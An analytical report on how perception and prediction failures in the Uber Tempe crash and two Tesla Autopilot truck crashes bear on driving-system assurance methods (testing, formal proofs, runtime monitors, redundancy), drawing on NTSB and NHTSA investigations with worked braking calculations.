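# Perception failures in automated driving crashes as evidence about assurance methods

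## What can a crash show about an assurance method?

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a list of the objects around a car, each with a position, a speed and a class such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. The car acts on this list, so it may fail to brake for a person who is missing from it, or brake for a listed object that does not exist. After some crashes, investigators have recovered enough data to reconstruct the list from the last seconds before impact.

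An assurance method is any procedure meant to give grounds for believing that a driving system is safe enough. Engineers may test the system, prove properties of it mathematically, monitor it with other software while it drives, or give it a backup. A well-recorded crash offers an outside check on all of these methods, because the failure is real and nobody designed it to suit a particular one. But the record covers only what happened, and whether a given method would have caught the failure is a counterfactual question. The evidence for answering it varies. Sometimes investigators measured the relevant quantity, or an engineer simulated the crash with one component changed. Often there is only an inference from how the method works, and hindsight makes that inference seem more reliable than it is.

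### From sensor to brake

A man wheels a rubbish bin across a two-lane road at night while a car approaches at 20 metres per second (45 mph). In a car of the classical design, separate modules handle him one after another. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this design as a sequential pipeline. One such pipeline is publicly documented in detail because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, examined the software of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the car's sensors as a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars with a range of up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras.

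Laser light and radio waves bounce off the man and the bin and return to the sensors. Detection software groups the returns into an object at a certain place. Classification software then labels the object, and Uber's software used the labels vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". Tracking software links each detection to the one before to build a tracking history, and calculates speed and heading from the stored positions. Path prediction software then estimates where the object will move. Uber's software assigned some classes a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a travel lane, and combined the goal with the tracking history to generate possible trajectories. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as standing still. A planner chooses a course and speed that keep clear of the predicted paths, and a controller turns the plan into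 steering and braking.

A perception failure can sit at any of the first five steps.

| Step | A possible fault | What reaches the planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | Dark clothing returns too little light | Nothing |
| Detection | Software discards the returns as clutter | Nothing |
| Classification | The label is "other" instead of pedestrian | An object presumed to stand still |
| Tracking | Software takes each new detection for a new object | An object without a speed |
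| Path prediction | Label and speed are right, but the forecast has him stop at the lane line | A path that stays clear of the car |

In every row of the table, the car can hit the man even if the planner and the brakes work as designed. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls this weakness of modular systems error propagation. A small early mistake, such as a misread traffic light, can lead to a wrong path and a collision. The link between tracking and prediction is especially direct in the arrangement that *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) labels "detect-track-predict", because the predictor's input is the tracked past positions. Strictly, perception ends with the list of objects, and path prediction is a separate module that follows it. The table includes prediction because the planner works from the forecast, and a wrong forecast can lead to a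 wrong path even when the object is labelled correctly.

Newer systems separate these steps less clearly. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that in 2024 Tesla replaced the whole chain in its Full Self-Driving software with a single neural network running from camera input to steering and braking. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that some of these end-to-end networks still expose intermediate results. Where a network does not, an investigator may have no label or predicted path to examine, and may be able to establish only that the car steered or braked wrongly.

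### Who is driving, and where

Partial automation, or Level 2 on the scale published by the standards body SAE International, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5 and does the whole driving task, usually within set conditions. A human must be ready to take over on request at Level 3 but not at Level 4. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, counts a test car with an operator behind the wheel as an ADS if its developer intends the mature product to be one.

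Whether a system counts as partial automation depends on the human's duty, however capable the software is. The supervised systems that Nebot and Berrio Perez call "L2++" can drive a whole urban trip without intervention, but their drivers remain responsible throughout. A missed object therefore means something different in a partially automated car, which is designed to rely on the driver to notice it, than in a driverless taxi.

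Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function that brakes when a collision appears imminent. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), such features can accompany any level of automation, although avoiding crashes is part of an ADS's own task.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and lighting for which engineers designed a system. According to the NTSB, Uber's ODD covered premapped urban and rural routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. Software enforced only some of these limits. It prevented the system from engaging off the mapped route, but the operator was responsible for avoiding heavy rain. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, observe that developers often specify the ODD incompletely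 and leave the rest implicit in the data they happened to collect. If the man with the bin falls inside the ODD, the developer has undertaken to handle him, whether or not the data contained anyone like him.

### Four kinds of method

Engineers test a system by running all or part of it on chosen inputs, on a road, on a track or in a simulator, and comparing what happens with what they wanted. They do most testing before release and repeat it when the software changes. Passing a test is direct evidence of how the system handles the inputs they ran, but only indirect evidence of how it handles anything else.

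Formal methods use a mathematically described set of inputs instead of chosen ones. Formal verification proves that a model of the system satisfies a specification, a precisely written property, for every input in that set. For a neural network, Ghalan and colleagues do this by computing a range that must contain the output. The work is usually done before release, and the guarantee covers only the specified property and the described inputs.

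A runtime monitor is software that checks a system's inputs or outputs while it drives and raises an alarm when they look wrong. Cheng and colleagues explain that the true list of objects is not available on the road, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as two sensors that disagree, physically impossible motion, or an object that vanishes between frames. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a type of runtime monitoring that compares an input with the model's training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from checking that the system is still within its operational design domain (ODD) and from looking for signs that this particular model is about to make an error.

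Redundancy is a second sensor, algorithm or braking function that can do the job when the first fails. Like a monitor, it operates while the car drives, and the two overlap in practice. A radar is a monitor if its readings are used only to flag possible camera errors, but it provides redundancy if it can stop the car when the camera has missed something.

### When would a method have caught a failure?

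Three conditions must all hold. The failure must be within what the method checks (scope). The method must give its signal early enough for someone or something to act on it (timing). The signal must also change what the car or its developer does (effect). It is easy to establish one condition and assume the others.

Return to the man with the bin, an invented case. He walks at 1.4 metres per second. The car's software detects him 60 metres ahead, three seconds before the car would reach him, labels him "other" and predicts that he will stay where he is, in the opposite lane. The car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so from 20 metres per second it needs

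20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

to stop. Braking has to begin about 1.4 seconds before the moment of impact.

Suppose the developer had tested two hundred night-time crossings, all by people with empty hands, and the car had passed every one. The failure would still have been outside the scope of those tests. If one test had included a person with a bin, the timing condition would have required only that the result arrive before the car went on the road. The effect condition would then have depended on what the developer did with the result. Repairing the classifier or removing night driving from the operational design domain (ODD) would have met it, but filing the result for later would not.

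A proof might not have protected the man either. An engineer might prove that the planner satisfies the specification "the car brakes for every object whose predicted path crosses its own", and the proof would be sound. The planner would have satisfied this specification even in the crash, because the man's predicted path never crossed the car's. The error was in the prediction, and the specification doesn't require predictions to be correct.

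Scope is harder to settle for an OOD detector. The training data might contain thousands of bins and thousands of pedestrians, and whether a man behind a bin counts as unfamiliar depends on how the detector measures similarity. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guerin and others, describe OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's mistakes, since models handle some strange inputs correctly and fail on some ordinary ones. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin and Dutta, 2025) adds that an unfamiliar input need not lead to a violation of any safety property. To be relevant in this case, an alarm would have to be triggered by the man and the bin, not by, say, an odd street lamp in the same image.

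Suppose the car now has a monitor that compares positions over time, so its scope includes a supposedly stationary object that has moved more than a metre. If the monitor needs ten frames at ten frames a second to tell walking from sensor noise, it raises the alarm when the car is 40 metres away, and immediate full braking stops the car about 11 metres short of the man. But if a parked van hides him until he is 45 metres away, the alarm comes at 25 metres, and the car still hits him, at roughly 7 metres per second (16 mph) instead of 20 metres per second.

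Cheng and colleagues stress this delay between an error and its detection, during which the car keeps moving. Safety engineers call the available margin the fault-tolerant time interval. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) defines it as the time after which a failure becomes critical and within which the system must reach a safe state. The van also shows that timing is a matter of degree. A signal that comes too late to avoid a collision may still make it survivable, so whether it would have prevented the crash and whether it would have reduced the impact speed are separate questions.

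Effect is the easiest condition to overlook. The monitor's alarm may go only to a log file, or the engineers may have disconnected it from the brakes because it also went off for swaying branches. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the harm from false alarms (warnings or braking commands without a real hazard) as lost availability, because each needless intervention takes a working perception component out of use. If engineers tune a monitor to give few false alarms in daily driving, it may also give no alarm for the man with the bin.

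Finally, suppose the car also has a separate AEB function that brakes for anything in its path, so the wrong label no longer matters. The man enters the two-metre-wide strip in front of the car only about 0.7 seconds before impact, when the car is 14 metres away. The backup covers this failure and slows the car, but even with full braking from that point, the car still hits him at about 14 metres per second (32 mph).

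### Who investigates

Two U.S. federal agencies examine such crashes, with different powers. The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation and, under the U.S. Code's *General authority* section, investigates the highway accidents it selects. It establishes the facts and a probable cause, does not assign blame, and issues recommendations. It cannot compel anyone to carry them out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* confirms. After the Tempe crash, the board's recommendations included that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary. A finding of probable cause also does not evaluate an assurance method. In Tempe, the board named the test operator's distraction as the probable cause, and the evidence about perception is in the factual part of its report.

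NHTSA looks for safety defects and can demand information from manufacturers and order recalls. Most recalls are called voluntary, but many of those follow an NHTSA investigation, according to Edmunds' *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled*. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that these reports are not a representative sample, in part because many Level 2 cars record little and their makers may never hear of a crash. The published files give road conditions, the object struck and a narrative, which a company may ask to keep confidential. For the Tempe crash, Uber gave the NTSB more detailed evidence, the driving system's recorded output, which showed each label and predicted path alongside the time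 left to impact.

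## What went wrong in the Tempe crash of 2018?

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the Volvo with a developmental automated driving system (ADS), which had been driving for about 19 minutes with one test operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the car's left, at a place without a crosswalk. Street lamps lit the dry road, and the ADS reported no sensor fault during the trip.

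### The last 5.6 seconds

The table summarizes the timeline that NTSB investigators built from Uber's recorded data and a playback of the sensor output. Each label and predicted path applies until a later row changes it.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Detected her for the first time and estimated a speed |
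| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | Started afresh with a new object, without history or speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | Changed the label, so again had no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | Kept the label and combined a short history with a vehicle's usual goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static and left lane, alternating | Lost the history at every change |
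| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | Changed the label, so again had no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Kept the label and applied a bicycle's usual goal |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer past her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Found the steering plan no longer possible and began one second of "action suppression" |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
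| 0.02 | | | Disengaged when the operator turned the wheel |
| 0 | | | Impact at about 39 mph |

The speeds used in this timeline are well supported, because Volvo's control modules recorded the car's motion separately and investigators found their data consistent with Uber's. The labels and predicted paths come from Uber's data alone.

The official account also changed during the investigation. According to Fortune (2018), the preliminary report of May 2018 listed the sensors' labels for Herzberg as unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle, and put the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report lists "vehicle" first, puts the recognition at 1.2 seconds, and adds the repeated switching between labels, which explains much of what followed.

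### How the software lost her path

Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. It classified her as a vehicle and estimated her speed, which the NTSB does not give. Four tenths of a second later, lidar detected an unknown object in the same area. The software treated this as a new object and could not determine its velocity, although radar had just supplied an estimate. The ADS combined sensor data under a priority scheme that favoured certain sensors and more recent observations. This scheme probably explains why the radar estimate did not carry over, but the NTSB does not say so.

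Whenever the software changed its label for the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions to estimate her speed and direction. Although she was moving steadily, the software treated her after each change as an object with no motion history. The timeline lists four label changes individually after lidar first detected her, and several more between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

The software's prediction of an object's movement depended on the object's label. The software presumed that an object labelled "other" was stationary, and treated it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. This rule suits a traffic cone, but it meant that a person labelled "other" who was walking towards the lane from the side would not count as a possible obstacle until she was already in front of the car.

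Uber's software assigned the goal of following the lane to anything it labelled a vehicle or bicycle, so it predicted that Herzberg would move parallel to the car. It did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, but it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed velocity. A pedestrian label might therefore have produced the right forecast, provided that the software detected her continuously and kept that label.

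Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough by itself. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had a full second in which to accumulate positions. The NTSB gives no walking speed for Herzberg, but she crossed the 13.6-foot-wide left through lane in about 2.4 seconds, or at roughly 1.7 metres per second. She would have moved well over a metre sideways during that second, yet the software still predicted a path along the lane. The NTSB cautions that its timeline omits many factors the prediction process weighed, so the reason is uncertain. Plausibly, the software gave more weight to a bicycle's usual goal than to the observed motion. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes and can give pedestrians the goal of crossing midblock. Uber's later re-simulation of the crash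 tested these changes together with others, so it does not show the effect of each one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The assumption that she was static delayed a response and also led the software to plan to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. That plan no longer worked 0.3 seconds later, when the label returned to "bicycle" and the software placed the bicycle in the car's own lane. The same change of label at 2.6 seconds had produced a static path, and the board does not explain the difference. Neither forecast had her crossing the road, and the software recognised the emergency from where she already was.

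### Why did the label "pedestrian" never appear?

The NTSB gives two slightly different explanations for why the system never labeled the victim as a pedestrian. In the factual section of its report, it attributes both the missing label and the wrong predicted path to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. In its analysis, it says the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it attributes the missing label to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

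In the first account, a design rule prevented the system from applying the pedestrian label. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* gives this account, reporting that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk. In the second account, the label was available, but the classifier did not choose it.

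The second account fits the rest of the evidence better. The board's description of path prediction includes a provision for pedestrians who are not near a crosswalk, which would be pointless if the software could never label anyone there a pedestrian. The first account also rests on a sentence that gives one reason for both the wrong label and the wrong path, and that reason explains the wrong path much more naturally. But the board published no classifier scores or other internal values that would show which account is correct.

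What went wrong affects what an assurance method would have had to find. An engineer could read the design and find a rule against labelling pedestrians away from crosswalks, but finding that a classifier fails on a person pushing a bicycle at night requires evidence about how it behaves on such inputs.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³.

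When the ADS detected an emergency, it suppressed its planned braking for one second. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator time to take over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because a false alarm could have sent the car into an extreme and unnecessary manoeuvre. IEEE Spectrum says the system alerted the operator when suppression began, but the NTSB's final report states that it gave no alert at that point. The alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact.

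If the hazard remained after one second, the ADS braked if it could still avoid the collision within the two limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because it would not brake hard merely to reduce the severity of an impact.

Together, these rules left the car very little chance of avoiding a crash in an emergency. An emergency was defined as a hazard that braking within the limits could not resolve, yet after waiting one second, the car would brake only if braking within the limits could now resolve it. If an obstacle stayed in place, the wait made a collision harder to avoid. The ADS would therefore brake after suppression only if the hazard had eased, perhaps because a pedestrian had almost cleared the lane, or if its first estimate had been wrong.

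*Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, as reproduced by Urbanism Next, said that emergency braking manoeuvres "are not enabled while the vehicle is under computer control". The final report described a narrower restriction, since the ADS could brake at up to 7 m/s² when that would prevent a collision.

The car slowed from 44.8 mph at 3.9 seconds before impact to 40.5 mph at 0.2 seconds because its route included a right turn at the next intersection. The software had planned this slowdown at 3.6 seconds, and it was not a response to Herzberg. Because of a communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the gentle slowdown planned at 0.2 seconds began before impact.

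The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable in a developmental system, where engineers expect false alarms. But the system was also designed not to brake just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and the NTSB objected to this combination because it removed protection on a public road.

### What could braking have achieved at 1.2 seconds?

The board did not publish how far the car was from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency, so the distance here is this report's own estimate from the recorded speeds. The car was then travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second). It covered about 18.7 metres in the next second and 3.6 metres in the last fifth of a second before impact, a total of about 22.3 metres.

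With constant braking at 7 m/s², the speed on reaching that point would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second,

or about 17 mph. The jerk limit makes this figure unattainable. If braking builds up from zero at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would have reached Herzberg after 1.23 seconds. By then it would have lost only

½ × 5 × 1.23² ≈ 3.8 metres per second.

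| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the later jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) at once | The car stops after about 20.7 metres |

The car was already decelerating at about 1 m/s² for its turn. Including this lowers the speed in the second row to about 31 mph. The last row uses the average deceleration that Tempe police judged the car could achieve on that road. It leaves a margin of about 1.6 metres, which braking a tenth of a second later would have eliminated.

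These figures also assume that Herzberg stayed in the car's path. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² at once, it would have arrived nearly half a second later, giving her time to walk perhaps another 0.7 metres. The damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, the side she was heading for, so a slower car might have struck her differently or missed her, but the recorded data are not enough to determine this.

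Removing action suppression while keeping both braking limits would have made a modest difference. To stop within those limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 41 metres away. At that moment the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. To stop in time, it would have needed to forecast her path correctly about a second before it detected any danger.

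### The operator

The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before impact and kept her eyes there for five seconds. Nearly everything in the timeline, from the first radar detection to the start of action suppression, happened during that glance. She looked up about a second before impact, so the alert at 0.2 seconds could not have prompted her. She began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

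An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. When radar first detected Herzberg, the car was at the end of a curve and still under an overpass. Drivers in a curve do not usually scan outside their lane, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her then. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet (74 metres) from where it struck her, as she was entering the left through lane. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped the car in time.

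That estimate looks cautious. It is close to the 3.9 seconds minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one at constant speed. By the arithmetic above, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have been just enough, so a driver would have had about 2.7 seconds from the end of the curve to notice her, react and start braking.

Visibility was better than the videos suggest. Herzberg appears in the recordings from the forward-facing cameras only about two seconds before impact, and NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the operator told police she "came out of nowhere". Investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much more than the dash camera showed. In a police test four nights later, an officer driving the crashed Volvo could see a colleague with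 a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres). He was driving at 5 mph and presumably expected to find someone there, so the test is better evidence of what the lighting allowed than of what an unsuspecting driver would have noticed. Even a much shorter distance would have been enough, because the car needed only a little over 20 metres to stop once it was braking fully.

The camera inside the car showed the direction of the operator's gaze but not the bottom of the console. The NTSB inferred that she was looking at her personal phone, which she had put there before the drive. Records from a streaming service show that her account played a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the ADS tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later claimed in court that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees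 while "The Voice" was playing, according to Fox News. In all three accounts, she was looking away from the road.

The operator spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the console, and she glanced at it 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. On her first loop of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, a decline in attention among people who monitor a system that rarely fails. Uber had cameras that could have revealed the habit, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

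Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, NHPR reports.

### Perception, prediction, planning and supervision

The perception failure was in classification. The sensors detected Herzberg in time, and the ADS kept tracking an object at her position until the impact, but it never classified her correctly and never kept the same classification for much more than a second.

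Prediction failed because of its rules for turning labels into paths. None of the labels the system gave Herzberg assigned her the goal of crossing the road, not even "pedestrian", because she was not at a crosswalk. The loss of tracking history was partly a perception failure and partly a prediction failure. According to the NTSB, the software treated a relabelled object as new, which is a tracking fault, and left out its old positions when generating a path, which is a prediction fault. The unstable label did serious harm only because the design tied an object's history to it.

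The planner relied on these forecasts, which did not indicate a need to avoid her until 1.5 seconds before impact. The planner also had faults of its own. In an emergency, it waited one second before acting, limited how quickly braking could build up, and made no attempt to reduce the force of a collision it could not prevent. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory automatic emergency braking, which might have acted independently of the planner and its forecasts.

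Uber relied on the operator's supervision to make up for these weaknesses, and the board found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone. It cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine.

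The board's statement of cause does not include a perception or prediction fault. In a separate finding, the board said that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk of its system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The board reasoned that a system still in development will make such errors, so testing one safely on a public road depends on the safeguards around it. Uber had reason to foresee this error. Its cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported meeting pedestrians who crossed midblock, and its own training course prepared operators for such encounters.

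## Why did driver-assistance systems miss crossing trucks and stopped vehicles?

Uber's software tracked Elaine Herzberg for most of the last 5.6 seconds before the crash but misjudged what she was and where she was going. In two fatal Tesla crashes in Florida, the software apparently never identified the semitrailer across the road ahead as an obstacle, and neither driver braked or steered to avoid it. Both cars were using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation (Level 2) system. Its cruise control holds a set speed or follows a slower vehicle, and its Autosteer keeps the car in its lane.

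### Two trucks in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, near Williston, a truck turned left across the path of a Model S on US Highway 27A. The car hit the side of the trailer, passed underneath and lost its roof, and the driver died. Shortly before dawn on 1 March 2019, a truck leaving a farm in Delray Beach crossed US Highway 441 in front of a Model 3, with the same result. The table draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) for Williston and its *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* for Delray Beach.

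| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the car | 74 mph (limit 65) | 69 mph (limit 55) |
| Conditions | Clear afternoon | Clear, just before twilight |
| Movement of the truck | Left turn across the car's lanes | Crossing from the right at about 11 mph |
| Use of Autopilot | 37 of the trip's 41 minutes | Autosteer on for the last 9.9 seconds |
| Last sign of the driver | Raised the set speed 1 minute 51 seconds before impact | No force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds |
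| Evidence about detection | No record of the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object | Camera software did not consistently detect and track it, and never matched it with radar |
| Warning or automatic braking | None | None |

These two accounts of detection are less detailed than Uber's timeline. The Williston finding is inferred from the lack of a logged detection. Tesla gave the NTSB 53 recorded variables, which show that cruise control registered a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but never in the last 95 seconds. The only camera images that investigators recovered came from an unrelated event. Only Tesla had the software to read the data, so nobody outside the company could check whether a sensor had responded weakly to the truck and the software had discarded the response before it reached the log.

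Tesla described what its perception system did in the Delray Beach crash, but the NTSB published no frame-by-frame record of it. Tesla said the system did not "consistently" detect the truck, which suggests that the camera software picked it up at some moments and lost it at others. The camera's sensing was probably not the problem, because its saved video shows the truck moving across the road. The fault more likely arose later, when software had to detect the truck in those images and keep tracking it.

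A system that waited until the truck was directly ahead had less than a second to recognise it and begin braking. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint, roughly 12.8 metres from the front of the truck. If the truck was moving at a steady 11 mph, its front would have crossed the car's path about 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 80 metres away. The car needed 68 metres to stop if it braked at 7 metres per second squared, which left about 0.4 seconds to react. If the tyres could deliver 9 metres per second squared, the system had about 0.9 seconds.

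An attentive driver would have had more information, because he could have watched the truck roll past its stop sign, and the NTSB judged that he would have seen it in time. There was much more time at Williston, where the board calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

### Systems built for the car in front

Tesla's automatic emergency braking (AEB) was meant to prevent rear-end collisions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the agency's account of its Williston investigation, describes how the system's camera and radar were tailored to that task. The camera used a chip from the supplier Mobileye that relied on a large set of images of the backs of vehicles to identify targets. The side of a trailer was not a true target in that set. The radar was designed to pick out vehicles moving along the same line as the car. The system braked only when both sensors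 agreed, so a miss by either one prevented braking.

But the training images cannot be the whole explanation. According to the NTSB, when cruise control was on, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided that the radar detected it too. Cruise control was on at Williston, so the Tesla could in principle have braked for the trailer even though it looked nothing like the back of a car. At least one of the two sensors must therefore have failed to detect the trailer even as an unclassified object.

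Tesla was not unusual in leaving out crossing traffic. Between 2007 and 2011, a consortium of carmakers worked with NHTSA on tests for automatic braking. They validated tests for rear-end collisions but not for crossing paths, because no system they tried, in any configuration, responded reliably. The systems usually recognised the crossing target "very late or not at all". The consortium's report explained that the target is in view only briefly, its movements are hard to predict, and a system sensitive enough to catch it would also brake unnecessarily more often.

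After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their automatic emergency braking (AEB), and none said that its system was designed to brake for crossing vehicles in model years up to 2016. In the agency's track tests, a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing or turning in front of it. Three years later, Tesla told the NTSB that the AEB in the Delray Beach car was not designed for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed.

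### Why radar discounts what stands still

Radar is good at measuring how quickly a car and an object are approaching each other. If the car is travelling at 70 mph, it closes on a vehicle doing 50 mph at 20 mph, and on very little else on the road at that speed. It closes on a stopped vehicle at 70 mph, the same speed at which it approaches road signs, bridge supports and overpasses. Braking hard for all of these would also be dangerous, especially to the driver behind. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), on two later crashes of Ford cars, explains that such structures cause false detections of static objects, and that manufacturers may therefore delay or withhold emergency braking when radar alone detects a stationary vehicle.

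The same reasoning probably applies to crossing trucks, although neither agency published the radar returns from the Florida crashes. Radar measures an object's motion towards or away from the car. A truck crossing at right angles has almost no such motion, so its closing speed is nearly the same as a bridge's, even while it moves sideways at 11 mph. To tell the two apart, the software has to track the object's sideways position over time or rely on the camera. At Delray Beach, the match may be missing because the radar detected the truck but the software dismissed it as background, or because the radar never produced a usable object.

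Weather does not explain either crash, unlike some later Tesla crashes in fog or sun glare.

### Roads outside the stated limits

A system that cannot handle crossing traffic may still be useful on roads without it, and Tesla's owner's manuals described roughly that operational design domain (ODD). Drivers were to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and the Model S manual referred to roads "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". According to the NTSB's summary, the Delray Beach car's manual described a system designed for areas without cross traffic.

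Neither road had limited access. US-27A has intersections and private driveways. On US-441, 34 side roads and driveways joined the five-mile stretch around the crash site, and guards at the farm estimated that about a hundred large commercial vehicles passed through its gate every day.

The software let the drivers use Autopilot anyway. It required lane markings, a fastened seat belt and a minimum speed, but it did not check for intersections. It could already distinguish between kinds of road. Before reaching US-27A, the Williston driver had been on State Road 24, which has no central divider, and there the car limited him to 5 mph above the speed limit. The NTSB found that on US-27A, which has a grass median, the software recognised a "preferred" road and would have allowed up to 90 mph. Tesla used road type to cap speed and, after the crash, to adjust the timing of hands-on-wheel warnings,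 but not to prevent Autopilot from engaging.

Tesla also described the limit in different ways. It told NHTSA that Autosteer was designed for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings. US-27A met that description, and US-441 very probably did too. A driver who relied on the divider rule would have had little reason to think that a farm entrance was a problem.

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five sent replies that the board found acceptable, but Tesla had not officially responded when the board reported on Delray Beach in January 2020.

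There is a fairly strong case that enforcement would have prevented the Delray Beach crash. The driver switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. If the car had refused to engage Autosteer, he would have had to keep steering and would probably have watched the road. This is still an inference, because inattentive people also drive into trucks without any automation. At Williston, the driver had used Autopilot for most of a 41-minute trip, so it is harder to guess how he would have driven without it.

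### A defect, or a system working as designed?

In June 2016 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE16-007) of 43,781 Tesla cars. It closed the case in January 2017, having identified no defect in the design or performance of automatic emergency braking (AEB) or Autopilot, and no incident in which they had failed to perform as designed. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

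As well as considering the technical limits, NHTSA accepted that Autopilot requires the driver's full attention. It found that Tesla had taken into account during development that drivers might be distracted, fall asleep or use the system on unsuitable roads. In its view, Tesla's safeguards appeared to deal with any unreasonable risk from such misuse. NHTSA also calculated that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer in these cars. That figure is weak evidence about Autopilot because it covers all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on.

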